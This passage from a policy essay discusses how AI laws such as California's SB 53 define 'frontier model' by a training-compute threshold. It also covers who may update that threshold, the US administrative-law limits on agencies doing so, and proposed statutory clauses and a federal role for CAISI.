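An earlier version of SB 53 would have allowed a faster response. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, first by January 2027 and then every year. If the attorney general did nothing, the threshold of 10^26 would have stayed in force. By September the legislature had responded to opponents' concerns, as the committee recorded, by replacing this power with the department's recommendations. This went against the advice of the governor's working group, whose draft report, quoted in BCLP's *From Veto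 to Victory*, said thresholds should be "readily updated to avoid ossification".

Opponents of that version reasonably objected that the attorney general, an elected official, would both decide whom the act covered and enforce it by suing them. The legislature could have met this objection by giving the power to decide coverage to the Department of Technology.

### Criteria that favor compute

The department inherited the attorney general's list of considerations almost unchanged. It must take into account:

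- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law;
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies;
- whether a person can tell, before training or deploying a model, that the definition will apply;
- how complicated it is to decide who and what is covered;
- whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer.

A capability test is more complicated to apply than a compute threshold, and it can't establish before training whether the definition covers a model. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large pre-training run begins, which they can do because they have to set aside the chips in advance.

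For released models, a capability test may be easier for third parties to verify than an operation count. An inspector with the developer's records can check the count, but a university or a rival company cannot, whereas anyone with access to a released model can test what it does. This advantage does not extend to models that a company uses only internally.

The department has to take these considerations into account, aiming for earlier and simpler determinations "if possible", but none of them is decisive. The separately stated goal is that the definition should apply to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If most of a leading developer's models are below 10^26, a definition that misses them does not meet that goal, even if it is simple, verifiable and can be applied early. The department could recommend a lower compute threshold, which does well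 on every consideration, and add a power to designate capable models below it.

Under the final text, the department also "shall align" with a definition in federal law, to the extent that this is consistent with the act's purposes. The July analysis does not mention this requirement. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act or the FRONTIER Act with a threshold of 10^26, the department would have to recommend the same number or explain why that number would defeat the purposes of SB 53. A federal threshold could therefore keep California's out of date even if Congress left the state law in force.

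Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, had suggested four more considerations in their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*: how closely a measure tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clear it is, and how well it adapts over time. The first and last would have strengthened the case for a capability test. But Arnold and Bernardo considered compute hard to circumvent and still favored it as the initial filter, with capability thresholds as a complement.

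### What to put in the statute and what to leave to an agency

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* distinguishes a statutory definition, which a legislature enacts, from a regulatory one, which an agency writes under authority from the legislature. Passing a statute takes more time and political effort, and more people can block it. Agencies can usually write more detailed rules, change them more often and employ specialists. But a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is immune to some legal challenges that can defeat a regulation. An agency can interpret or add detail to a statutory definition but generally can't override it.

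A legislature can combine the two. The statute might define frontier models as the most capable foundation models and those that materially increase a catastrophic risk, and direct an agency to publish the number of operations and the tests that identify them. Executive Order 14110 took this approach. SB 53 puts the number in the statute, so no agency can correct it. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model every year, subject to a state board's approval, but the final version would have let the agency change only the compute figures. Arnold and Bernardo are therefore mistaken that the final SB 1047 had no updating mechanism except for inflation.

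The power to adjust a threshold may not be enough to keep a definition current. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and *Legal Considerations* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years afterwards. An AI agency that could adjust only the compute threshold would face the same problem if developers found a way to build frontier models with little training.

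### How American law limits a federal agency

A federal agency that wants to change a regulatory definition normally has to follow the notice-and-comment procedure:

1. It publishes the proposed change in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.
2. It gives the public time to comment.
3. It considers the comments, responds to them and publishes the final rule.
4. It waits at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect.

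According to *Legal Considerations*, the first three steps take several months to several years. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. If the whole process took 18 months and the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, that requirement would fall nearly fivefold between the proposal and the day the rule took effect. An agency could allow for this by choosing a threshold suited to the date when the rule will start to apply.

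An agency can issue a rule faster by skipping some or all of the rulemaking procedure for "good cause", and in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait for one of its rules on AI chips. Congress can also pass a statute that sets a deadline for the final rule or shortens the comment period.

The agency must then be able to defend the rule in court. Until 2024, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court now decides for itself what the statute means and follows the agency's reading only as far as it finds that reading persuasive. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan gave the rules that will constrain AI as an example of what courts would now decide.

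For example, a federal energy law covers "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy defined them as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court upheld the definition because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court would instead choose the better of the two readings.

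Suppose Congress copied SB 1047's May 2024 definition, which covered models expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If an agency announced that this meant 2×10^25 operations in 2027, it would be interpreting the statute, much as the Department of Energy did, and a developer that used 3×10^25 operations could challenge the figure. If the statute explicitly directed the agency to publish a figure every year, *Loper Bright* would not prevent the agency from doing so. But permission to publish a compute figure might not allow the agency to use a different measure, so Congress would have to authorize that too.

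A very broad authorization could be challenged under the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its legislative power to an agency. Congress may still delegate rulemaking if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for violating the doctrine only twice, both in 1935, and it applied the same lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Some justices want a stricter test that would let agencies fill in only the details.

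The major questions doctrine is probably the greater risk. It requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. The Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), when it ruled that the agency could not rely on a little-used provision to move electricity generation away from coal. An agency with an express power to adjust a compute threshold should be safe if it lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. It would be at much greater risk if it used a general power to "update definitions" to cover every company that builds on a frontier model.

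These doctrines apply to federal agencies. California's agencies answer to state courts and state rulemaking law, so *Loper Bright* was no reason for the legislature to take the power away from the attorney general.

### Setting limits on the power in advance

Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because a threshold will go out of date by default. They also take the objections to updating seriously. Companies cannot plan if the law may change suddenly. Legislators fear that an agency will stretch a law about extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots, or multiply the number of regulated models many times over. A state agency may also lack the knowledge to choose a good definition.

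Their main answer to overreach is a purpose clause that limits what the agency may do with the definition. It differs from the anti-avoidance clause of the same name, which concerns a developer's motives. One of their examples would let an update bring in a model only if that model is among the most advanced so far in some domain or makes a particular harm much more likely. Another would direct the regulator to exclude models that it confidently believes pose little or no material risk. To make updates more predictable, they propose regular reviews with fixed procedures, consistent timelines and adequate notice. They also say the statute should name a competent agency, give it access to experts, and list the evidence it must consider.

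A purpose clause would help in court too, since it gives the agency an intelligible principle and shows what the legislature meant to authorize. Its limits are only as firm as its wording, though. "Most advanced" could mean the best three models or the best fifty. A numerical limit is cruder but more reassuring, and a statute can have both:

> The department shall review the definition of "frontier model" every six months and publish its reasons for changing or keeping it. It may change the number of operations, or add or substitute another measurable test, so that the definition covers the most capable foundation models and those that materially increase a catastrophic risk. It may not reduce the number of operations more than tenfold in any twelve months. A change takes effect 90 days after publication.

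Under this clause, the department could lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations at its first review but could not reach 10^24 for another year. The second step should worry software companies because it would cover open models that businesses adapt for office work, such as Qwen3.5, at roughly 3.7×10^24 operations. The department would have to justify that step under the purpose clause, and the legislature would have a year to intervene.

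Developers would still object that a company may plan a training run under one threshold and finish it under another. A notice period is a safer concession than letting every model keep the threshold that applied when its training began, which would allow a developer to start a small run just before each change and keep adding to it for years. Ninety days should be enough to write a transparency report, but developers would need longer if the law required a licence or a costly audit.

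Updates also need to remove models from the definition. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exemptions for models that have fallen out of use, or that have not contributed to a specified risk after months on the market. These exemptions could release an old model like Grok 3 without raising the threshold for newer ones.

### A federal definition maintained by a testing office

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, responsible for the definition. CAISI would consult industry, base the definition on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and follow a set process for updating it. The think tank worries partly that legal definitions will diverge further as each government revises its own.

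CAISI is a sensible candidate because it already does some of the necessary work. The Carnegie Endowment cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models, which were below SB 53's threshold, were far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. A federal definition would also influence California's law through the alignment clause in SB 53, so a good one could improve both laws.

The proposal leaves several problems for Congress. CAISI sets standards and runs tests but is not a regulator, so the statute would have to make CAISI's definition binding and specify how much notice developers get. The companies it consults will include those with the most to gain from a narrow definition. The office's priorities can also change with the administration. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and changed its priorities in 2025. A president who disliked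 the law could let the definition go without updates until it no longer covered any models.

Congress could guard against neglect by having the statute halve the compute threshold automatically whenever CAISI missed a review. Two missed yearly reviews would lower the threshold from 10^25 to 2.5×10^24, which is low enough that large AI companies would themselves press CAISI to do its job.
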